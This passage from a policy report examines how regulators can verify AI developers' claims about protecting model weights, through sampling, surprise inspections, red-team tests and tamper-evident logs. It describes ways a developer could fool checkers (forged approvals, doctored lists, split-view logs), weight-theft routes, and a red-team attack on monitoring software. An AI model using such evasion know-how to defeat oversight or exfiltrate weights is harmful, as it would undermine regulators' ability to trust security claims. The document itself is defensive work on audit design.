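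Sampling by people is more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether somebody properly reviewed each of last year's exceptions. Even then, the sample supports a weaker claim than the developer's. It can show that fewer than 5% of the exceptions lacked a proper review, whereas part D of the claim about the weights requires every exception to have had one.

### Repairs before the visit

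The calculations so far assume that the developer changes nothing between learning of the check and when the sample is drawn. If 5% of its servers lack a control and two weeks' notice lets it repair four fifths of them, only 1% still lack the control on the day of the visit. A sample of 59 servers then has only about a 45% chance of including one. A clean result would be accurate for that day, but a regulator might well take it as evidence about the whole year.

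Research on air pollution suggests that people behave differently when they know the date of a check. The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring sites measure particles in the air only one day in six, which costs about half as much as measuring every day, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Sites that measured every day showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared after a site shut down, so the schedule was very probably the cause.

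The difference was small, at 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal standard. The places with the most to lose from a high reading therefore seem to have prepared the most. Zou also found that on days when the monitors were running, local governments were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

Restaurant inspections are a closer comparison, because inspectors count deviations from rules. Casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas often contain several restaurants, and an inspector may visit more than one on the same trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, while the others have an average of 84 minutes between the inspector's arrival and their own inspection. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, compared each of 1,312 restaurants with itself across 8,375 inspections. When a restaurant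 was inspected first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and found 31% more of the violations most directly related to foodborne illness than when it was inspected later.

Nearly all of the difference was in faults that staff could correct quickly, such as not washing their hands, and hardly any was in faults such as bad plumbing or pests. Makofske also checked whether inspectors getting tired later in their shifts explained the result, and found no sign that it did. An engineer at an AI company could use 84 minutes to switch an alarm back on, remove a former employee's account or restore the two-approval rule, but not to redesign the network. Short notice therefore probably distorts evidence about settings much more than evidence about design.

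Preparation may also make compliance worse between checks. During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected the kitchens of hospitals and nursing homes by scheduled video call. Because inspectors could miss violations on camera, Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, looked separately at five rules that they check with a thermometer or test strip both in person and by video. Inspectors found 53% fewer violations of these rules on the scheduled calls, and the decrease disappeared when surprise visits resumed. On the first surprise visits, they found 25% more violations across all the rules than the average before the video calls began, which suggests that the kitchens had become less careful.

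These percentages don't apply to AI developers, whose controls have little in common with a kitchen's. But developers have the same incentive to prepare for an inspection, and engineers can change many settings faster than kitchen staff can clean.

### Look-back periods and surprise

One remedy is to draw items from a look-back period, one that ended before the developer learned of the check. If the checker draws from last March's reads, a repair made this week doesn't help the developer, because it doesn't change whether the control worked in March. The method works only for controls that leave records, and only if nobody has altered those records since.

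A checker needs to visit without warning to verify anything that leaves no record, such as whether guards check badges at the server hall. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced random spot checks as one of four ways to time an embedded assessment, alongside regular reviews, reviews after a significant change and reviews whenever the developer chooses. They point out that nuclear, drug and food inspectors already arrive unannounced. Spot checks are a useful addition because a review after a significant change depends on the developer to report the change.

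Staff know about a surprise inspection once the inspector reaches reception, so the inspector should start with whatever they can change fastest. Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to a large building together so that they can inspect different restaurants at the same time. A regulator's inspectors could similarly copy the settings at all of a developer's sites within the same few minutes.

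A developer may also prepare for a particular inspector. In Florida, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than those who had been there before. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, attribute this partly to restaurants learning what their usual inspector cared about, and partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit. Rotating inspectors would help with both problems.

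Checks don't need to be a surprise if they are continuous, as they were at the sites that measured pollution every day. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly, including configurations. But this covers only the systems that the developer has connected to the monitor, so the checker still needs a complete list of the developer's systems.

### Doctored lists

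A checker usually draws a sample from a list the developer supplies. Suppose 600 of last year's 12,000 reads lacked a second approval, and the developer deletes them from the list before handing it over. A sample of any size from the remaining 11,400 will show no missing approvals. The developer could also wait for the draw and then remove only the sampled reads that lack a second approval, claiming they were test entries listed by mistake.

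To prevent later removals, the checker can require the developer to commit to the list by publishing a hash of it before the sample is drawn. The hash won't reveal rows that the developer left out from the start, so the checker also needs to compare the list with a second source that the developer can't easily adjust to match.

People sometimes create gaps in the evidence by not recording it. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether American pollution monitors stopped working when local governments expected bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer measurements on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the researchers found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

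In an interview with Resources, Zou described how a programme that limits power plant emissions deals with missing data. If a plant reports too little data, the agency fills each gap with the plant's highest value from the recent past, and very little data goes missing. A security checker could similarly count every missing approval record as a deviation. Honest developers would sometimes be penalised because a server crashed, but they would have a strong reason to keep their record-keeping systems running.

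### Evidence written after the draw

When the checker requests a sample, the developer learns exactly which records the checker wants to see. If 600 reads lack a second approval, the developer would have to forge 600 approvals to fool a checker who examined every read. But if the checker names 59 reads and gives the developer a week to find the paperwork, the developer needs to forge only about three approvals, because only about three of the sampled reads lack one.

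The best remedy is for the checker to extract the evidence himself. As soon as he has drawn the reads, he could search the live approval system and save a copy of the results before anyone else knows which ones he chose. If the developer won't allow this, the checker can at least ask for a fixed copy of all the records before the draw, as in a sealed review.

Extraction still can't reveal that a record was false when it was written. If an approver lets a colleague use his password, the record will show two approvals even though one person made both. The checker may discover this by asking a few approvers where they were when their approvals were recorded, or by comparing the approvals with the record of who was in the building.

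### Election audits as a model

Election officials have unusually detailed procedures for committing to the evidence before drawing a sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the result the voting machines reported. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to catch and correct a wrong outcome.

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires the state to publish the risk limits more than a month before election day. For statewide contests, these may not exceed 5% in audits that compare individual ballots. Each county must keep a ballot manifest, independently of the voting system, that lists the batches of ballots, the number of ballot cards in each and the container that holds them. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, the county must upload the manifest and the machines' reading of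 every ballot, along with a hash of each file.

On the thirteenth day, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at an open meeting until they have a number of at least 20 digits. A published method turns this number, called the seed, into a selection of ballots. The state announces the selection before midnight. In each county, people from different political parties then fetch the ballots from sealed containers, check the seals against the records, and compare each ballot with the machines' reading of it. If the sample doesn't meet the risk limit, the state draws more ballots and may eventually require a full hand count.

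Nobody can know on the tenth day which ballots the dice will select, and by the thirteenth any change to the machines' readings would break the match with the hash. A dishonest official would therefore have to choose which readings to falsify without knowing which ones the auditors will examine.

The sampling formula shows why a modest number of ballots is enough. If the reported margin between two candidates is 1%, the machines must have misread at least 0.5% of the ballots to have named the wrong winner, because one misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes. A random sample of 598 ballots would include at least one of those misread 95% of the time. In practice auditors examine more, presumably so that a few harmless errors don't force a full count. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026)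 gives a figure of around 1,200 for Connecticut, where voters cast about 1.7 million ballots in 2024.

An AI developer could follow the same order without publishing its records. It would add a long random string to each of the 12,000 rows, hash each row separately, and send the regulator the hashes, which take up less than a megabyte. The regulator would then roll the dice in front of the developer and other witnesses. The developer would reveal only the 59 selected rows and their random strings, and the regulator would check them against the hashes. The other 11,941 rows would stay secret, although the regulator would learn how many there were.

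The parties should roll the dice only once. *SOBA* (2011), a proposal for election audits that protect the secrecy of votes, includes this rule and would let observers contribute to the seed. If 5% of the items are deviations, a random sample of 59 will contain none of them about one time in 20. Someone who could reroll in private until he got such a sample would need only about 20 attempts on average.

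### Checking the list itself

Election audits also show that a trustworthy list takes a lot of work. Fuller and colleagues warn that an audit can be invalid if the errors in this list, called the manifest, are about as large as the margin of victory. Officials therefore often count the ballots in every batch by hand. In their model of large states with moderate margins, this counting takes at least 95% of the total time.

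They propose a faster method, in which officials weigh the ballots to get a rough count, accurate to about 10%, use it to test the more precise machine count, and then count a few randomly chosen batches by hand. For California and a margin of 3%, their model cuts the time for an audit that compares individual ballots by a factor of roughly 438. A checker could similarly estimate the number of servers in each hall from its electricity use, and then count the servers in a few randomly chosen rooms. This might reveal that a developer had left a tenth of its servers off the list. Election auditors can tolerate a small error because they only want to know who won, but this would be a poor way to find a single hidden server.

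Fuller and colleagues also suggest sampling in the opposite direction, by picking a paper ballot at random and looking up the machines' record of it. In a server hall, the checker would pick a position in a rack, read the machine's serial number and look for it on the committed list. This can find unlisted machines in that hall, which a sample drawn from the list cannot. Two machines with the same serial number would both match a single row, so the checker must watch for repeated numbers, as Fuller and colleagues do for ballots.

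Election auditors have one large advantage over a security checker. Voters can look at their paper ballots before casting them, so the ballots provide evidence that doesn't depend on the machines. But these audits check only the counting, according to *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023). They don't reveal whether ineligible people voted, and they assume that nobody altered the ballots after they were cast. Officials can cover some of this gap with a separate compliance audit, which *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes as a check on things like voter registration, physical security and the records of who handled the ballots.

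An AI company's approval software usually writes the only record of each approval, and nobody outside the company has seen it. A tamper-evident log would reveal changes made after the software writes an entry, but the original entry could still be false.

### A simple inspection game

A check can find a deviation, and the prospect of being checked can also persuade a developer to comply. Game theorists have studied this effect since the arms control debates of the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications including arms control, accounting and pollution.

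In the simplest version, complying costs the developer *c*. Violating the rule saves *c* but brings a penalty *F* if the inspector catches the violation, which happens with probability *q*. The expected penalty is *q* × *F*, so violating is cheaper unless *q* is at least *c*/*F*. If a control costs $2 million a year and the penalty is $10 million, the chance of detection has to be above 20% to deter a violation. If the penalty is smaller than the cost of complying, no amount of inspection will deter a developer that cares only about money.

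Random selection lets a few inspections deter many developers. Suppose a regulator oversees ten developers and can inspect three a year, and a surprise inspection catches a violation 95% of the time. If the regulator picks the three at random and keeps their names secret, any developer that commits a violation has a 28.5% chance of being caught and is better off complying. If the regulator announces the names in January, the other seven know they won't be inspected that year.

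The developer can also learn from past visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. But a regulator that always makes one visit a year and comes in March has none left for the rest of the year. It could instead roll a twelve-sided die each month and visit whenever it rolls a one. A visit in March would then not change the chance of a visit in April, though about a third of years would have no visits.

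The speed of detection also matters. *Timely inspection and deterrence* introduces a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. For model weights, this could be very short. The thief who copies 49 gigabytes a day to stay below the alarm threshold has a terabyte after 21 days, and a single inspection on a random day of the year has about a 6% chance of falling within that period.

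In the game, a violation is a deliberate choice by someone who knows *c*, *F* and *q*, but many real security failures aren't choices. If engineers have forgotten a backup server, the company can't weigh the cost of protecting it against a fine, so a higher fine would help only by giving the company a reason to search for forgotten servers. Employees who steal weights do choose to, but the company pays the fine, and the employees probably expect to have left before the inspection.

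Even for deliberate violations, the penalty may have to be out of proportion to the saving. Suppose protecting one more server costs $10,000. If the inspector draws 59 servers out of 10,000, the chance of detecting a single unprotected server is 0.59%, so the fine has to be about $1.7 million to deter the violation. The developer would also lose a lot if someone stole its model, so it has a reason to protect the server even without a fine. But the simple game leaves out the harm to other people, which could be far greater than the developer's loss or any penalty it could afford.

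### Advance notice

Developers have good reasons to want notice of a visit. They have to vet the inspectors, make sure the right engineers are available, and conceal secrets unrelated to the check. Letting in anyone who claims to be on an urgent inspection would also give thieves a new way into the server hall.

Repairs before a visit are arguably also a success, because the point is to protect the weights. Food safety research offers some support for this. Reske and colleagues (2007), in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, concluded that announced inspections appeared to help restaurant managers keep control of food safety themselves. A developer that spends two weeks looking for faults may find some that no sample of 59 would have included.

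By contrast, the kitchens in Maricopa County corrected faults for the scheduled video calls, but when surprise visits resumed, they did worse than before. The two findings may be compatible, since a programme that helps managers improve is different from one that only gives them notice to tidy up. But a regulator can't tell from a clean announced inspection which has happened. Charnock and colleagues are similarly concerned that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to select documents and influence what staff do.

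Most practical reasons for notice concern the visit itself and don't require the developer to know which items the inspector will examine. A regulator could vet a group of inspectors each January and agree on a telephone number the developer can call to confirm who they are. It could then give two days' notice of a visit, but draw the sample of servers and records only after the inspectors arrive. The records would cover a past period and be drawn from a list the developer had committed to months earlier. A few visits a year could still be unannounced, to check things that leave no record.

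Two days is still much longer than the 84 minutes that made a difference in Las Vegas. On an announced visit, an inspector should therefore expect any setting that an engineer can change quickly to be correct, and should rely on the older records to learn what it was before the announcement.

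## Simulated attacks whose results stay confidential

Inspecting settings and records can show that a control was working, but not that it would stop an attacker. Even if every sampled read of the weights had two approvals, the second approver may be accepting requests without reading them. A tester can check this by submitting an unjustified request. Part E of the claim about the weights, that a capable attacker couldn't get around the other controls, is a resistance claim. The most direct way to test it is to have someone attempt an attack.

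Many companies pay for penetration tests, in which specialists look for weaknesses, often in a single system. But a real attacker can combine a minor weakness in one system with an employee's mistake elsewhere. European financial regulators therefore require a broader test, which covers a bank's staff and procedures as well as its software and is carried out on its live systems.

### Threat-led testing of European banks

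The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant banks to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules, which also cover large payment companies, exchanges and insurers. The rules follow TIBER-EU, a testing scheme that the European Central Bank (ECB) maintains.

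The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. Within six months, the bank has to list its critical functions and the systems behind them, and choose "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. For an AI developer, the flag could be a file of random numbers that is as large as the model and stored beside the weights under the same controls. The testers could then show that they can copy a terabyte without touching the real model. A small file wouldn't be a fair test, because copying it wouldn't set off an alarm for large transfers.

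A small control team of the bank's own staff manages the test, and test managers from the authority supervise it. The defenders, who would respond to a real intrusion, don't know about the test. According to the regulation, they would otherwise be more alert than usual, which is the same problem that surprise inspections are meant to solve. However, the bank's management has months of notice and could strengthen the defences before the attack begins.

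An outside company then spends about four weeks researching who might attack the bank and what attackers could learn about it. The company proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. The testers turn these into a plan, which the control team and the authority must approve.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report their progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they don't spend the whole test on one obstacle. The control team can also suspend the test if it endangers the bank's systems.

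After the attack, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers describe what they did, the defenders describe what they noticed, and within ten weeks the two groups go through the attack together. The bank then sends the authority a summary and a remediation plan. For each shortcoming, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible for the repair and when they expect to finish. Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The process can easily take more than a year.

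### What the attestation certifies

The attestation lets authorities in other EU countries accept a test instead of repeating it. The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) covers the dates, the functions in scope, the length of the attack, the other authorities involved and the documents examined. It has no space for the result, so a bank can get the same attestation whether its testers reached every flag or none.

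The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says that a test does not end in a "pass or fail", because its purpose is to help the bank improve. This approach is reasonable because the bank hires the testers and helps choose the scenarios, so it would have a strong incentive to make the test easy if it could fail. But an insurer learns very little from the attestation about whether a resistance claim is true.

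Authorities can usually learn more than the attestation contains. DORA requires the bank to send its own supervisor the summary of findings and the remediation plans along with the attestation, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2022). Foreign authorities that observe the test also receive the summary and the plans, and those that took no part can get them by agreement.

An AI regulator could use a similar arrangement, where it reads the summary while customers and insurers see only the attestation. It could make the attestation more useful by waiting until the developer has fixed the serious weaknesses and the testers have retried the same routes. The attestation could then state that none of those routes still works, which would give an attacker little help.

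### Force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests whether guards can protect nuclear plants from armed attackers. These force-on-force exercises take place at each plant every three years. A mock adversary force with simulated weapons and explosives tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. NRC inspectors first walk around the site and run tabletop drills. They then design attacks on the site's possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command.

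The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, doesn't state how much notice plants get. But the guards can hardly be surprised, because the inspectors have already visited and the plant has to provide two guard forces, one for the exercise and one to keep protecting the site. The exercise therefore tests how well guards respond to an attack they expect, while a bank's test also covers whether the defenders notice an attack at all.

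The NRC publishes the results only in aggregate. In 2025 it completed 33 exercises in 18 inspections and rated 30 of them effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It cancelled three more because of bad weather and a gap in government funding. From 2018 to 2025 it rated eight exercises ineffective, never more than two in a year. The public report doesn't identify the plants where these eight took place, and the details are in a separate nonpublic enclosure. That enclosure is apparently restricted rather than classified, since the NRC told Congress that it had no classified items to report for 2025.

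All eight ineffective exercises led only to "Green" findings, the NRC's grade for very low security significance. The count of ineffective exercises is more informative than the grade, because someone who saw only the grade might not realise that a plant had failed to show it could carry out its protective strategy effectively.

Aggregate results hide which sites are weak because there are many sites. With two ineffective exercises among 18 inspections, an attacker who picked an inspected site at random would have at most a one in nine chance of finding one with an ineffective result. If a regulator tested three AI developers and announced that testers had reached the weights at one of them, the chance would be one in three. An AI regulator therefore can't rely on aggregation as much as the NRC can.

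After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself. It wants plants to identify their own deficiencies, and the change is part of a wider effort to reduce regulatory burden. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the NRC for phasing out a programme that Congress required after the September 11 attacks.

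An inspection now normally includes two exercises, which are more likely than one to reveal a weakness. If an attack would succeed 30% of the time, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is 51% with two independent exercises and 30% with one. A plant that designs its own exercise could also choose an attack it expects to defeat. Banks help design their tests too, but the authority must approve the plan and can refuse the attestation. The new exercises may be less of a concern if the NRC keeps a similar veto.

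### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The formula for clean samples shows how much weaker, if each attack counts as one item. The highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* independent failures at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent tests, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
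|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |

If ten simulated attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. At that rate, there is a 59% chance that at least one of three real attackers would get through. A bank tested every three years would need 27 years to get from its first test to its tenth, and its systems would have changed completely by then.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but three scenarios in the same test are not. The same people carry them out using the same research, and one control might stop all three attacks. If an engineer switched that control off a week later, all three might succeed. But testers can try many routes in 12 weeks and report how close they came, so a regulator that reads their account can learn more from one long test than the first row of the table suggests.

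The result also depends on the access the testers start with. To test the claim that no single employee can copy the weights, they need to start with an employee's access. If they start outside the company and never get in, they learn almost nothing about what an employee could do. Administrators are employees too, so the testers should also try with an administrator's account. A regulator needs to know what access and leg-ups the testers received to interpret the result. A bank's summary lists the leg-ups, but the attestation doesn't have to.

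A test also provides evidence about absence claims, such as a developer's statement that it has never seen a theft, because the defenders report which of the testers' actions they detected. If the testers took 20 steps toward the weights and the defenders noticed only three, that statement would be much less reassuring, even if the testers never reached the weights.

### Attackers with state resources

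The results apply only to attackers like the testers. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't face the same limits of time, resources, law and ethics as testers. Its framework requires contracts to forbid testers from blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees, all of which a foreign intelligence service might do. So if testers fail to copy the weights, that doesn't show that the two-approval rule would stop an attacker who tried to bribe both approvers.

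An intelligence service may also know of software flaws that no commercial tester has found. A government could lend its specialists to a regulator, but they would probably be reluctant to use their best methods, because the joint review would reveal those methods to the developer's staff.

The control team can partly solve this by giving the testers what a state could have obtained. If a state could bribe an engineer, the testers can start with that engineer's access and see whether the remaining controls stop them. The ECB similarly allows banks to give testers information that an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or ethical limits could have obtained. Starting with the engineer's access doesn't show how hard the engineer would be to bribe, so the regulator has to judge that separately.

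The NRC instead specifies the attacker in advance, in a "design-basis threat" that sets out the characteristics, equipment and tactics a plant must be able to defend against. An AI regulator could do the same for developers, so that all tests would be of the same claim. Doing well in these tests would not show that a developer could withstand stronger attackers.

### Who sees the test report

A full test report is among the most dangerous documents a developer could hold, because it describes routes that skilled people have already tried, including those that worked. An attacker with only a floor plan or a list of weaknesses would still have to work out how to use it. The defenders' report adds which steps nobody noticed. In a bank's test, the authority and the bank share these documents as follows.

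| Document | Main contents | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' report | Routes that worked or failed, weaknesses and their causes | Control team, defenders, test managers |
| Defenders' report | Actions they detected, with extracts from the logs | Control team, testers, test managers |
| Summary | Scope, routes, flags reached, leg-ups, weaknesses | The testing authority, the bank's supervisor, observing authorities |
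| Remediation plan | Shortcomings, repairs and expected completion dates | The same authorities |
| Attestation | Scope, dates and conduct of the test | The bank, its supervisor, and authorities asked to recognise the test |

The remediation plan is sensitive even if it looks less harmful than the testers' report, because a thief could learn from it which weaknesses are still open and for how long. The bank may not have to submit the plan until more than four months after the simulated attack ends. The control team can begin urgent repairs during the test, but other weaknesses may remain open throughout those months.

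The ECB calls the testers' and defenders' reports "highly sensitive" and requires controls on who reads and shares them and how long anyone keeps them. Participants use a code name for the bank. The testers must securely delete any passwords and keys they obtained and remove the tools they installed.

The test managers can also ask for versions of the reports without sensitive information, such as the names and network addresses of machines. An authority might do this to limit the damage from a break-in like the one at CISA. But removing these details doesn't make a report safe if it still explains how one weakness led to the next. An AI regulator could reduce the risk further by reading the full report on the developer's premises and keeping only a short summary.

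### Tests of AI developers

DORA's testing rules cover financial companies, and the NRC's exercises cover nuclear facilities, so neither requires an AI developer to have its protection of model weights tested and the results reported to a regulator. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring software tested that software's resistance, but it didn't target the systems that protect the weights.

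A regulator could receive the results of a confidential test at an AI developer without the public ever hearing of the test, so outsiders can't conclude from a lack of public reports that no test has taken place. The regulator could publish that a test took place, its scope and the kind of attacker it simulated without revealing the findings.

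## Logs that reveal later tampering

After a simulated attack, the defenders use extracts from their logs to show what they noticed. A checker who samples last year's reads of the model weights also depends on logs. In both cases, the company under examination keeps the records and has a motive to alter them in its favor.

An ordinary audit trail is a list of events that software records as they happen. An administrator can usually edit it, and the edited list looks as genuine as the original. A developer can't honestly promise a tamper-proof log, which nobody could alter, because whoever controls the disks can at least wipe them. The developer can still alter a tamper-evident log, but someone who holds the right digest can detect later changes or deletions.

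### A hash chain

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which the software hashes each new record together with the previous digest. Suppose a log of reads has three records. The digests in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:12, server 14, two approvals | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 11:40, server 31, one approval | a904 | e35b |
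| 3. 15:05, server 14, two approvals | 52df | 0b86 |

If somebody changes "one approval" to "two approvals" in the second record, that record's digest changes. The third record's text stays the same, but its digest also changes because it covers the second digest. A regulator that received 52df that evening can recompute the chain from the three records and see that it now ends in 0b86. If somebody deletes the third record instead, the chain ends in a904, which doesn't match 52df either.

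The chain can't reveal tampering if the developer holds the only copy of the last digest, because whoever alters a record can then recompute all the later digests and produce a valid new chain. For 12,000 records, this takes a fraction of a second. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a framework called AuditableLLM that keeps a hash chain of every update to a model. The paper states that changing an entry undetected is computationally infeasible, but this is true only if someone outside the developer has kept a digest.

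A chain is also a poor way to show a regulator one record. To prove that record 5,000 of 12,000 belongs to this simple chain, the developer has to hand over the 7,000 records that follow it.

### A Merkle tree

A Merkle tree solves this problem by hashing the records in pairs. With eight records, the software first hashes each record, then hashes the digests two at a time until only one is left.

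| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Single records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h1–2, h3–4, h5–6, h7–8 |
| Halves | h1–4, h5–8 |
| Top | h1–8 |

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record 3, the developer gives the regulator the record and three digests, h4, h1–2 and h5–8. The regulator then does the following:

1. It hashes record 3 to get h3.
2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h3–4.
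3. It hashes h1–2 with h3–4 to get h1–4.
4. It hashes h1–4 with h5–8 and compares the result with the top digest it already holds.

If one character of record 3 had changed, the last step would give a different top digest. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log of 12,000 records needs at most 14 digests. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) also puts a different byte in front of a record than in front of a pair of digests before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.

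A consistency proof shows that a new log is the old log with records added at the end. Suppose the log had six records in March and has eight in April, and the regulator holds the top digest from each month. The developer supplies the digests h1–4, h5–6 and h7–8. The regulator hashes h1–4 with h5–6, which should give the March digest. It then hashes h5–6 with h7–8, and hashes h1–4 with the result, which should give the April digest. If both match, the regulator has learned that the first six records are the same in both logs without seeing any of them.

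### What the regulator holds and learns

A regulator can therefore keep just the top digest and the number of records. An intruder who broke into the regulator's files, as happened at CISA, would find a 64-character digest instead of a year of access records. When the regulator later picks 59 reads at random, the developer reveals only those 59, with an inclusion proof for each.

A hash hides a record only if nobody can guess the record's contents. The proof for record 3 includes h4, which is the hash of record 4. Suppose each record contains only the minute, the server and the two approvers, and the regulator knows the day. With 1,440 minutes, 400 servers and 190 possible pairs among 20 approvers, there are about 109 million possible records. A computer that hashes a million guesses a second could try them all in under two minutes, and the guess whose hash matched h4 would reveal record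 4.

The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each record before hashing it. With a 128-bit string, trying every possibility at the same speed would take far longer than the age of the universe. Each record needs its own string, which the developer reveals only when it opens that record. If all the records shared one string, opening a single record would make the others guessable again. The developer also has to keep the strings, because it can't open a record without the matching one. A regulator should treat a lost string like any other missing evidence and count the record as a deviation.

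Random strings don't hide how often something happens. Otsuka and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents that repeatedly prove their identity. Even if each proof conceals the contents of a credential, the timing and number of the proofs show in detail what an organisation's agents do. If a developer sent a new top digest after every read of the weights, anyone who saw the digests arrive would know when its engineers were at work. The developer could instead send a digest every hour, whether or not anything had happened, and add dummy records so that every hour has the same number of records. The regulator would then have to draw more records, because some of those it opened would be dummies.

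### Split views and witnesses

Suppose a developer keeps two logs of the same year. Its security staff use the first, which shows a single approval for each of the 41 reads from the invented example. The second log shows two approvals for each of those reads, and the developer sends that log's top digest to the regulator. Every inclusion and consistency proof from the second log succeeds, because nobody has tampered with it. Showing different logs to different readers creates a split view.

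Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their checks this way, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms solve the problem. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions two remedies: readers can compare what they have seen, or independent witnesses can check the log.

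A witness is an outside organisation that signs a top digest only after it has received a consistency proof linking it to the last one it signed. It sees no records, so the developer doesn't have to trust it with secrets. Suppose there are three witnesses and the regulator accepts only digests with two signatures. Two conflicting logs of the same length would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If one signature were enough, the developer could show one log to the first witness and the other to the second.

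Witnesses protect the regulator, an insurer and a customer from receiving different logs. They don't expose the two logs in the example, because the developer can have the false one witnessed and keep the true one for its own staff, who don't ask for signatures. An on-site inspector could catch this by computing the top digest of the log the staff use and comparing it with the regulator's.

The same comparison reveals a rollback, in which the developer presents an old but genuine version of the log to hide recent entries. The regulator can detect a rollback without an inspector if it has kept the latest digest it received.

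### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies Merkle trees to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Browsers accept certificates from many companies, called certification authorities. A careless or hacked authority could give a thief a certificate for a bank's website, and the bank might never find out.

Under the scheme, authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and a browser can refuse any certificate without one. Anyone can read the logs, so the bank can regularly check for certificates in its name that it didn't request. Anyone who holds a timestamp can demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't produce one, that is evidence of misbehavior.

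Laurie and colleagues point out that the logs can catch a wrongly issued certificate but don't prevent one. The thief can use the certificate until somebody notices it and persuades the authority to cancel it. A bank that never looks at the logs gets no warning. The logs also miss certificates that nobody submits, so browsers should reject these. Version 2.0 of the scheme, which replaces the original RFC 6962, has only experimental status.

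An AI developer could adopt a rule like the one for browsers. Its storage system would release the weights only after receiving confirmation from the log that the request had been recorded. An engineer could then no longer read the weights through the storage system without leaving a record in the log.

The bank's role is harder to copy. The bank can recognise a false entry because it knows which certificates it ordered, but no outsider knows which reads of the weights took place at a developer. The nearest equivalent is probably the approvers, who could each receive a monthly list of the approvals recorded in their name. An approver might notice if a colleague had stolen his password, but he would be unlikely to report a colleague he had lent it to.

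### The SCITT architecture

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has extended this approach from certificates to other statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, known as SCITT. The IETF published the document in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard.

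In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a product, such as a test result or an audit report, and submits it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. The sample receipt in the standard comes from a log of eight entries and, like the proof for record 3, contains three digests.

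The log must be append-only, must show everyone the same sequence of statements, and must hold enough information for authorised readers to repeat the service's checks. The standard does not specify how a service achieves this. If a statement is too sensitive to send, the issuer can register its hash instead. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even then, comparing the log with other databases might reveal the order in which a company built and signed its software.

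The standard is meant for software suppliers, but an auditor under the Illinois act, which leaves the full audit report with the developer, could use it too. If the auditor registered a hash of the full report on the day he finished it, an investigator who obtained the text four years later could check that nobody had changed it. The auditor should add a random string to the report before hashing it, so that an attacker with the public copy can't work out the blacked-out words by testing guesses against the hash.

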